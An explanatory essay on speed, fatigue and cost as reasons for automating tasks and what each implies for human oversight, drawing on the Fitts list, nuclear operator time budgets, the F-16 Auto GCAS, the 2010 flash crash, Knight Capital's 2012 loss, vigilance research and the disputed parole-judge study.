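# Speed, fatigue and cost as reasons for automating tasks, and what they imply for human oversight

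## What are the three reasons, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

Automation means having a machine carry out a task, or part of one, that a person did or could do. A task is one unit of work with an input and a result, such as reading a loan application and returning a yes or a no. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine can take over several of a bank officer's tasks without taking over the whole job. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for choosing which parts of the work go to people and which to machines. Three reasons for automating a task come up in nearly every field: people are too slow, they get tired, or they cost too much.

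Each reason compares a person with a machine on one task, and each needs its own evidence. The argument from speed holds when the person needs more time than the task allows. The time allowed, or time budget, runs from the first sign that someone must act to the last moment when acting helps. A loan officer may spend forty minutes on a file that a program scores in a second, but she is too slow only if the applicant cannot wait forty minutes. The argument from fatigue concerns change over time. It holds if the officer judges her twentieth file of the day less well than her second, while the program scores both the same way. A higher error rate over the whole day does not establish this, since her mistakes might be spread evenly. The argument from cost compares the price of results of equal quality. A program that costs a penny a file may be more expensive overall if it approves more bad loans.

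The remedies differ as well. A bank can clear a backlog by hiring more officers, but this does little to shorten the time it takes to read a single file, so extra staff rarely help when a person can't meet a deadline. Breaks and shorter shifts help with fatigue, but they cost money, so an employer who starts out concerned about tiredness often ends up arguing about wages.

### Where the reasons come from

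Speed, fatigue and cost were reasons to automate tasks before the electronic computer existed. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage and his friend John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two people had calculated separately by hand. The two sets did not match, and according to *Automatic Computation*, an account of Babbage's computing work, he exclaimed, "I wish to god these calculations had been executed by steam".

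Eleven years later, Babbage (1832), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, traced the advantages of machines mainly to three sources: the power they add to human strength, the human time they save, and the valuable products they make from common or worthless materials. He thought saving time was so broad an advantage that it might include almost all the others. Elsewhere in the book, he observed that fatigue depends on how often a worker repeats a movement as well as on its force, so light work can be more tiring than heavy work. With a light hammer, for example, most of the effort goes into raising the arm.

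He also counted among the great advantages of machinery its check on "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents". He thought the most useful device for this was the "tell-tale", a mechanism connected to a clock in a room that the night watchman could not enter. The watchman had to pull a string once an hour on his round, and the owner could then see which hours he had missed. Another device measured cloth as it ran through the finishing process. Some firms finished many hundred thousand yards a week at a low price, and paying someone to measure it all would have taken a considerable part of the profit. Cost was therefore already a reason to automate record-keeping. In both cases a person did the work and a machine kept the record, which is the reverse of what "human in the loop" usually means today.

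Babbage also stated the cost reason in general terms, arguing that the division of labour lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each process needs, in mental as well as mechanical work. The passage comes right after a description of the calculating engine he was then building. The two are closely connected, because once someone has split a calculation into steps simple enough for a low-paid worker, many of the steps are simple enough for a machine. But he knew of cases that none of the three reasons covers. When a few parts must be perfectly alike, he wrote, a manufacturer has to build special tools, even if they cost more than the parts, because the most skilful workers can hardly be that exact by hand.

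The best-known comparison of people and machines dates from 1951, when ten psychologists advising the American board that planned the future of air-traffic control had to guess which parts of the system people should run. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University (Fitts, 1951), lists eleven abilities. People seemed better than the machines of the day at six: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the right fact from a large store after a long time, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at the other five: responding quickly and with smooth force, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

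Some entries rested on measurement. For speed, Fitts cited a flight experiment in which blindfolded and disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft once they were shown the instrument panel. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion. On routine work, they noted that machines do not become bored or inattentive. The list does not include cost. Fitts and his colleagues accepted that any division of work means weighing safety and efficiency against money, and that there is probably one best mix of people and machines for a fixed budget, but they did not analyze the economics.

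The list is still right about what machines do better, but humans have lost some of the advantages it gave them. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries about the eleven entries. Respondents judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the list had assigned to humans. The survey measured opinion, not performance, and predates the present generation of AI systems. Reasoning from cases to a rule is no longer exclusively human either, since machine learning consists largely of deriving general rules from examples. Fitts and his colleagues had allowed for such changes, writing that they could not foresee what machines people would one day build.

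### Rules for dividing the work

Designers can turn such comparisons into different rules. The compensatory rule, which the Fitts list represents, gives each task to whichever party does it better. Under the left-over rule, designers automate everything they can and give people the remainder. Alphonse Chapanis, one of Fitts's nine co-authors, called that reasonable. Under the cost rule, designers automate each part of a system wherever doing so saves money. In the bank, the compensatory rule would have the program work out debt ratios while the officer judges the odd cases. The left-over rule would send her only the files the program can't handle, such as an applicant with income in three countries. Under the cost rule, she might also open the post if a machine for opening it cost more than her time.

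These rules require very different knowledge of the officer. Anyone applying the compensatory rule has to measure her speed and the quality of her work late in the day, and anyone applying the cost rule has to know her wage. The left-over rule can be followed by a designer who knows nothing about her, and Erik Hollnagel and David Woods attacked it on that ground, in a passage that Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation*, an essay on running large websites, quotes at length. What remains, they argued, depends on what technology cannot do, so people end up with two sorts of task: chores too cheap or infrequent to be worth automating, such as sweeping the floor, and problems too complex, rare or irregular for the designers to analyse. (Lisanne Bainbridge had made a similar point in her paper "Ironies of Automation".)

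Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 2000 that cutting the cost of each part of a system does not usually produce the best system overall. They accepted low cost as a valid reason to automate, provided that automation does not harm human performance in the resulting system.

The compensatory rule seems the fairest of the three, but it drew the deepest objection. In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the various versions of the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that an engineer making the comparison must describe the person's work in a machine's terms, and that some machine can eventually do any work described that way better. Carried through, the comparison therefore always ends with the person's removal. Jordan preferred to treat the two as complements, because people are flexible but inconsistent, machines are consistent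 but inflexible, and a system needs both flexibility and consistency. Fitts had noticed the same difficulty a year earlier, and by then he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Later critics, including Woods and Sidney Dekker, added that using a machine to make up for a human weakness always gives people new strengths and weaknesses as well, often ones the designers did not expect. An officer who no longer reads pay slips may lose the ability to spot a forged one. Fitts and his colleagues had made the same point about pilots who rely on the autopilot.

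Defenders of the list read it as a description of which tasks engineers actually give to machines, not as a design manual. As a description, it held up well for sixty years. In aircraft and factories, machines mostly gathered data and ran the routine controls while people diagnosed, planned and decided. In reply to Jordan, the defenders argue that the 1951 list kept certain abilities for people because nobody could describe them mechanically, so it did not imply that a machine could replace everything human. They also object that the critics' view is of little practical use, since an engineer who hears that people and machines are complementary still does not know whether to automate a particular task.

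Part of this defence is out of date, because it assumed that people would make the decisions, and a program that approves loans makes them itself. Its best point still holds, which is that nobody can tell whether a claim about speed, fatigue or cost is true without a comparison on the particular task. But that comparison covers only the task the machine takes over. Somebody may then have to check the machine, which is a new task that the comparison did not include.

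### In, on and out of the loop

How much a person checks depends on how much of the task is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For a loan application, a bank collects pay slips and credit records, estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, decides whether to lend, refuse or offer other terms, and then sends the letter and releases the money. It can automate each stage to a different degree. Many banks would let a program fetch the records and send the letter but have an officer make the decision.

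Engineers often describe degrees of automation using a ten-level scale, which *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and from level 5 upwards it can also carry out the suggestion. The more familiar loop vocabulary is coarser, with three terms that correspond roughly to three levels of the scale. The loop is the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and the terms mark where a person can still intervene in it.

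| Arrangement | Nearest level on the scale | The bank's refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop: the machine's action has no effect until a person approves or decides it | 5: the computer acts if the person approves | No letter leaves until the officer approves it |
| Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it | 6: the person has a limited time to veto | The letter leaves at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
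| Human out of the loop: no person can intervene while the machine acts | 10: the computer decides everything and acts alone | The letter leaves at once |

Levels 7 to 9 also fall outside the loop, because the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when the program's own criteria call for it at level 9. The officer can write to apologise for a letter, but she cannot stop it from being sent.

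People who are out of the loop can still have some control. The bank may have set lending limits beforehand, and an officer may study a sample of refusals every month. Human oversight is the wider term for any arrangement by which people limit, check, stop or correct a machine before, during or after it acts.

These ideas are older than the terms for them. Fitts described four possible futures for air-traffic control, ranging from a fully automatic system with no human operators, through an automatic one with a human monitor, to a system in which people made the main decisions with help from computers and better displays.

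Terms like "human in the loop" specify who has authority and when, but not how well the person uses it. An officer who approves each letter after a two-second glance is in the loop, and so is one who rereads the whole file. Even the careful officer may be working from a summary that the program compiled, so she decides on facts that someone or something else selected.

Suppose the bank automates its lending decisions because officers are slow, tired and expensive, then reassures the public that an officer will review every one. If she must approve each letter before it leaves, the time available for each decision must still include her reading. If she watches a stream of mostly correct decisions, her job is monotonous, and Fitts and his colleagues thought people were so poor at monitoring that machines should generally monitor people. For example, they wanted equipment that would make it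 impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The bank must also pay her salary, which reduces the savings from automation.

None of this is conclusive. Fitts and his colleagues asked for tests of their claim about monitoring, and the chairman of the committee that published it expected disagreement. Checking can also be much easier than doing the task. Comparing a stated income with a pay slip takes less time than assembling the file, and a reviewer who looks at a sample next week has no deadline to miss and can start rested. So for each reason and each way of arranging the check, we still need to ask whether the reason for replacing the person who does the task also counts against using a person to check it.

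## When is a person too slow for a task?

A person working against a deadline uses up time in stages. She has to notice the first sign of trouble, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and the machinery she operates then takes time of its own to respond. She can do the task only if all of this fits inside the time budget $T$:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{machine}} < T$$

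Suppose a driver doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a dry motorway comes over a rise and sees stationary traffic 120 metres ahead. (The numbers are illustrative.) If her brakes slow her by 7 metres per second every second, she needs $30^2/(2 \times 7) \approx 64$ metres to stop. The brakes must therefore take effect within the first 56 metres, which gives her a time budget of about 1.9 seconds. Suppose she needs 0.5 seconds to notice the cars, 0.4 to understand that they aren't moving, 0.2 to decide and 0.3 to move her foot, and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up force. The total is 1.6 seconds, so she stops with about 8 metres to spare.

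If the traffic comes into view at 100 metres, the budget shrinks to 1.2 seconds and the same driver hits the last car at roughly 47 km/h. An automatic brake that needs half a second in all would stop with about 20 metres left. On a wet road, where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, braking alone takes 112 metres and the automatic brake fails too. At 20 metres per second on the same wet road, the human driver would have a budget of 2.5 seconds and stop easily. So a person can be too slow because someone has set the pace too high, and a lower speed limit may then help more than a faster machine.

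Averages are also misleading here. If the average driver needs all the time available, roughly half of all drivers crash. Engineers who apply the inequality carefully therefore estimate how long slower people take and add a margin.

### Half an hour to think

Nuclear regulators apply the inequality more explicitly than almost anyone. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains its version in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. The time available runs from when the control room receives the signal that a safety system needs to operate to the last moment at which that system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. Engineers find that last moment by modelling the fault, and the time operators need by task analysis, simulation or observation.

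ONR adds a rule of thumb that nobody should have to intervene for about the first 30 minutes of a fault that the plant must be designed to withstand. The designer assumes that operators begin to act at 30 minutes even if an analysis indicates that they would be ready after 10, or at 40 if they need that long. If operators begin at 30 minutes and the action takes 5, the plant must be able to stay safe on its own for more than 35 minutes, or the designer has to find an automatic solution.

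ONR says that the half-hour figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face stress and many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. It does not come from a systematic analysis of the time operators need. On this view, operators are too slow only in that they need time to be reliably right. Where the diagnosis is trivial, ONR accepts much less time. For example, it may accept that a crane driver can react to an alarm in under 30 minutes, because he is already at the controls, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right response is always to stop.

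Other nuclear bodies also use the 30-minute figure, with small differences. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, which includes Germany's regulator, counts the 30 minutes from the event, not the alarm, and allows earlier operator action only if it is justified and regularly practised in a simulator. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for actions out in the plant as examples of minimum times.

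The United States has relied less on a single number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not let plant owners substitute an operator for the automatic protection of a safety limit, a position it restated in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). For other actions it used an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, first issued as the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). The standard gives criteria for deciding whether operators may start or adjust a safety system or the plant must do so automatically. It also allows operators to perform a safety action only where a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant past its design requirements.

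The NRC's notice describes a case in which a plant owner assumed how long operators would need for a task without measuring it. After a pipe break at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank, and then operators must help switch them to another source. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure in a way that left 11.3 minutes for the switch after a small break. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could do it in the worst case, when a particular valve failed to close. The simulator couldn't reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis left out believable operator errors that would have slowed the switch.

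According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), the NRC's independent advisers recommended in 1995 against using the standard to settle the general question, because nobody had made the technical basis for its numbers available for review.

The NRC's *Item B-17* records a 1982 estimate in which the staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the first, stressful phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later on. Despite this gap of up to a hundredfold, the staff rated new automation rules as only a medium priority, at an estimated cost of $72 million, and warned that the score could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without any new requirement, judging that better training, simulators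 and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The failure rates were assumptions, but the episode weakens the inference that an operator should be replaced because a machine is faster and more reliable.

### A jet that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot has far less time to react. A jet descending at 150 metres per second loses more than 230 metres in 1.55 seconds, the average time Fitts's disoriented pilots took to begin levelling out. A pilot who has blacked out won't notice the descent, however much time is available.

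The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The software pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of F-16 fatalities come from pilots flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, and the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably at a later date. Both organisations helped create the system and have a reason to advertise it, and their counts leave out any needless pull-ups. Still, individual cases are hard to explain away. One trainee lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because his aircraft recovered by itself.

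According to Air Combat Command, one design requirement is that the system activate only when it has to. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in its first save, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Waiting that long is sensible because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would keep taking the aircraft away from pilots who were in no danger. The pilot has nearly all of the available time to act, and the system takes over only when that time has run out.

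The pilot doesn't need to do anything, but Defence Blog notes that he can override the system, so he is on the loop in the terms of the previous section. This is close to the reverse of the British arrangement for reactors, where operators may start a safety system early but should not be able to cancel one that is working correctly. The difference seems reasonable, because a pilot may have good reason to be where he is, while ONR wants to guard against a frightened control-room crew in the first minutes of an accident. The override only helps a conscious pilot who sees that the system is wrong, and it offers no protection if the system fails to act.

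### Deadlines set by rivals

The ground is where it is, whatever other pilots do. In a market, by contrast, the last useful moment to buy at a good price is just before somebody else buys, so the time budget depends on how fast the competition is. If every trader were a person, a few seconds would usually be quick enough, and once some of them use programs, the rest are late. (Weapons mix the two kinds of deadline, since physics fixes a missile's flight time but an opponent chose to build a faster missile.)

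*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold positions only briefly. These firms demand immediate trades ahead of everyone else, and the resulting price changes cost all slower traders money. Being slow is a disadvantage here because others are faster.

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.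 The group had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the group had earlier taken over five hours to sell as many contracts using a mixture of manual orders and more careful programs.

High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the four minutes from 2:41, the price fell about 3 percent. Then, in under 15 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and ended up with only about 200 more. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

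Many firms trading individual shares had built pauses into their own systems so that staff could assess the situation before carrying on. Staff now had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether their trades would stand, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices and many withdrew altogether. Some went back to trading by hand, but they could cover only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few firms still trading, some orders went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. people had checked their data and come back, and most prices had returned to normal. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from where the shares had started.

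The regulators' staff concluded that a large automated sale can set off extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. Kirilenko and his co-authors found that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a later version of the paper, they added that these firms' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. In both accounts, a person made the decisive choice before the selling began, by leaving a price limit out of the program.

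The two sorts of pause also worked very differently. The five-second halt was too short for anyone to understand the market, yet the market recovered afterward, perhaps because buyers' orders and other programs had time to arrive. The firms' own pauses did give people time to think, but so many firms stopped at once that the market lost its buyers. A participant that slows down alone can lose money or make things worse for everyone else, whereas an exchange can stop everybody together.

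### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it had moved the part that counted completed shares and told Power Peg when to stop. In late July 2012 a technician missed one of the eight servers when copying over the new code, and nobody checked the work.

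Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. After the market opened at 9:30, orders reaching the eighth server turned on the old function, which kept sending out new orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were already complete. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

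Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when volume was high. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

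Knight's staff had 45 minutes, longer than the half-hour ONR would give a reactor crew, and e-mails had been arriving for an hour and a half before that. They noticed the problem quickly but could not understand it while the firm was losing an average of $10 million a minute. They could have stopped the router without understanding the problem. ONR's crane driver can act fast because his response is always the same, but Knight had not prepared a response. The SEC criticised the lack of clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers, which may be why nobody wanted to do it on a guess. That is a good reason for managers to decide in advance when to disconnect.

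The SEC rule that Knight broke required firms to decide such things in advance. Since 2011, brokers with direct market access had to have controls to block orders that exceeded a preset credit or capital limit or looked mistaken or duplicated. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to any control that could stop an order. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under the rule.

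### Limits, halts and approval

After 2010, regulators concentrated on ways to apply human judgment outside the trade itself. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, asked for "deep breath mechanisms" in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. The SEC and the exchanges began with trading halts, which stopped trading in a share on all US markets for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. SEC staff were also considering price bands, which US exchanges later adopted. These are gentler because trading continues inside the band. With a 10 percent band around a $50 share, nobody can trade below $45 or above $55. A pre-trade limit applies to a single firm and rejects an order before it reaches the exchange.

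In each case people choose a number in advance, when they have time to think, and a machine applies it when they do not. A trading halt also gives everyone in the market more time to decide, as a speed limit does for drivers. This is possible because traders' deadlines come from their rivals, whereas no regulator can give more time to the pilot of a diving aircraft.

The inequality also applies to a person who reviews trades instead of placing them, because she must still notice each request, understand it, decide and press a key. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, which is too fast for her to review each one. If she had to approve every trade, the firm would either trade at her speed or have her approve trades without looking.

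Some tasks, like the loan officer's pay slips, are quicker to check than to do, so a person who is too slow to do them may still have time to approve the result. A traffic controller who needs three minutes to devise a new route for an aircraft might confirm in thirty seconds that a proposed one is clear. Approval doesn't save this time when the reviewer would have to repeat the diagnosis, as a reactor crew would. For the driver above, an on-screen request for permission to brake would only add something else to look at.

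When there is no time for a person to approve each action, oversight has to rely on limits set beforehand, the ability to stop the machine while it runs, or review afterwards. Which of these helps depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether it can be undone. A stop would have saved Knight most of the money it lost because the loss grew over minutes, but it cannot prevent a collision that is over in a second. Later review can undo some mistakes, as when the exchanges cancelled trades in May 2010, although traders who did not know which trades would stand became less willing to trade. A collision cannot be undone, so preventing one depends almost entirely on limits set beforehand.

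### Tasks without a deadline

Many of the tasks that machines do faster have no deadline in this sense. An applicant who is buying a house in two months can wait for the loan officer. A program still saves the bank a great deal of time, because 600 applications a day at forty minutes each take 400 hours, the work of fifty officers on eight-hour days. The bank's case for the program is therefore about wages, and the bank should have to show what the officers cost and what problems they catch.

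One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what would happen if the answer came an hour later. The F-16 pilot would be dead, while the loan applicant would usually be no worse off. If the bank replies that customers would go to a competitor with instant decisions, the deadline is real, but it comes from competition, and a rule requiring every lender to have officers review refusals would remove it. Such a rule might still be a bad idea, since some applicants do need money today and all of them would pay for the reviewers. But the objection would then be about cost rather than how fast the officers can read.

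A deadline may also cover only one part of a task. A reactor's safety systems have to start at once, but nobody has to restart the reactor the same day. A bank that suspects fraud must block a card payment within a second or two, before the money leaves, but it can wait to decide whether to close the customer's account until an officer has phoned her. Speed is therefore a reason to automate the block, but not the account closure.

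## Do people tire as the argument says, and does watching a machine tire them less?

A task that isn't urgent may still tire the person doing it. Psychologists have collected the most evidence of this in tasks that involve watching for something that rarely happens.

Research on vigilance began with a problem in the Second World War. British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that gave away German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on how tank crews keep watch, reports that the airmen missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and good reason to pay attention. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

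Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. A pointer like the hand of a clock moved in regular steps against a plain white background, and participants had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. According to Gizmodo, this happened about 12 times per half-hour, or once in 150 movements if the pointer moved once a second. During a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and later experiments found it in many other tasks, usually within the first 20 to 35 minutes.

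Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the watch, and telling participants how well they were doing each reduced or removed it, according to Klein and Feltmate's history, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging participants to pay special attention made no difference.

It is less clear how far this applies to real work, because a participant loses nothing by missing a jump. Hancock, who co-wrote the survey about the Fitts list, has argued that the decrement comes from the experimenter forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which mammogram readers' ability to spot signs of cancer did not decline with time, and others in which people monitoring automated cars or military surveillance displays did get worse. The familiar curve is also an average that individuals often don't follow.

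### Seeing less and reporting less

A watcher who misses a signal may not have seen it, or may have seen something and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates the two. Suppose the loan officer checks pay slips for forgeries. Each slip looks more or less suspicious to her. Forged slips look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so she has to pick a threshold and query everything above it. If $H$ is the share of forged slips she queries and $F$ the share of genuine ones, her sensitivity $d'$ and her criterion $c$ are:

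$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. A higher $d'$ means she tells the two kinds of slip apart better, and a higher $c$ means she needs stronger evidence before she queries one. The table gives invented figures for the start of her session and for three ways it might continue.

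| Point in the session | Forged slips queried, per 100 | Genuine slips queried, per 1,000 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 84 | 159 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if she reports less | 69 | 67 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if she sees less | 69 | 309 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, if she doesn't look at one slip in five | 67 | 127 | 1.6 | 0.35 |

Counting only the forgeries the officer caught would show nearly the same decline in every case. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to the usual measure of vigilance for this reason. The last row is a particular problem because an officer who stares out of the window for part of the session appears to have become both less sensitive and more cautious.

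Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether watchers adopt a stricter criterion over time or lose sensitivity. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found lower sensitivity. Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and others pooled 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 conditions covered.

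Part of that loss may be an artefact, because in many experiments people raise so few false alarms that the number can't fall much further. Suppose the officer starts by querying one genuine slip in 1,000 and then becomes more reluctant to query any. An experimenter who shows her a few hundred slips will probably count no false alarms before or after, and will see only that she catches fewer forgeries, which looks like lost sensitivity. In 2016 Thomson and others tried to get around this by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals from a list that included some words for other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared only responses to these two kinds of word, participants had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling them apart.

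The best recent test is McCarley, Gyles and colleagues' *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), in which 356 people judged the distance between pairs of small marks on a noisy screen 40 times a minute. The researchers chose this setup because it should bring out any loss of sensitivity. Participants became more cautious and had more lapses, moments when they responded without regard to what was on the screen, but the evidence against a loss of sensitivity was decisive. Klein and Feltmate, writing before that paper appeared, thought it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss for every kind of monitoring task, and one task can't settle the question for all of them.

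The distinction matters because people who cite fatigue as a reason to automate usually assume that the ability itself wears out. If the officer can still tell a forged slip from a genuine one but has stopped looking, a change of work may be enough. If she has become reluctant to query slips, her employer can make a needless query less trouble for her.

### Why attention slips

One family of theories holds that watching is hard because attention draws on a limited stock of mental resources, which a continuous task uses up faster than the watcher can replace them. Performance does often decline faster on harder tasks, particularly in people who have slept badly. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which performance fell further when the task also required people to remember positions.

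In the opposing theories, watching is monotonous, so the watcher gets bored, begins to respond automatically and thinks about something else. In support, experimenters have found that people sometimes do worse on an easy watch alone than with a second task added, and that they report more stray thoughts as the session goes on. Making a task more varied can help. In the editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (2026), Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek describe two recent studies in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline, which is hard to explain if the resource has simply run out.

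Other accounts combine the two. According to the resource-control theory, the amount of attention stays constant, but the watcher gradually loses the control needed to keep it on the task. According to the opportunity-cost theory, she weighs the task, mostly without noticing, against more rewarding things she could be doing. One experiment found a marked decline with a light load and with a heavy one but none with a moderate one, although Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

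McCarley and his co-authors regard their findings as a challenge to the depletion theory, and the motivation studies support this. But sleep loss does make the decline worse, so boredom is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Lupiáñez and his colleagues doubt that any single theory will be enough. For someone deciding whether to automate, the theories differ most in their implications for the person left to watch the machine. If watching exhausts her, she needs less of it, but if it bores her, taking away the rest of her work will make her a worse watcher.

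### The parole judges

The loan officer's job, like most jobs, differs from watching Mackworth's clock because it involves making one decision after another. The most quoted evidence on that kind of fatigue comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 parole rulings that eight judges in Israel made on 50 days. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each of the three sessions and nearly none by the end.

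The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the prisoner's record, the seriousness of the crime and the individual judge. They suggested that a tired judge makes the easier decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took longer, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long. The number of cases a judge had already heard predicted the rulings better than the time that had passed, but the two are so closely related that they are difficult to separate.

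The argument depends on the order of the cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the original data and another 227 decisions, interviewed people who took part in the hearings, and found that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. These prisoners made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with a lawyer. Danziger and his co-authors replied with new analyses and maintained that legally irrelevant factors influenced the rulings.

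Glöckner (2016) found a problem besides case order by simulating the hearings. A judge who never tires could produce much the same curve, because favourable rulings take longer. A judge who wants to stop for lunch in six minutes will take a case he expects to be quick but put off one he expects to be long. The last cases before a break are then mostly quick rejections, and the cases just after it include the long ones he put off. This requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and his colleagues say that judges did not see the details of a case until the prisoner appeared, so the dispute is about whether judges could tell from something else, such as the presence of a lawyer.

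The size of the effect also counts against the hungry-judge explanation. If tiredness could cut the share of requests that experienced judges grant from two in three to almost none within a couple of hours, other courts and offices should have noticed something similar long ago. When the study came out, Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell University told *Nature* that the finding was too neat to be plausible, and he wanted to see it in another group of judges first (reprinted in Scientific American as *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, 2011).

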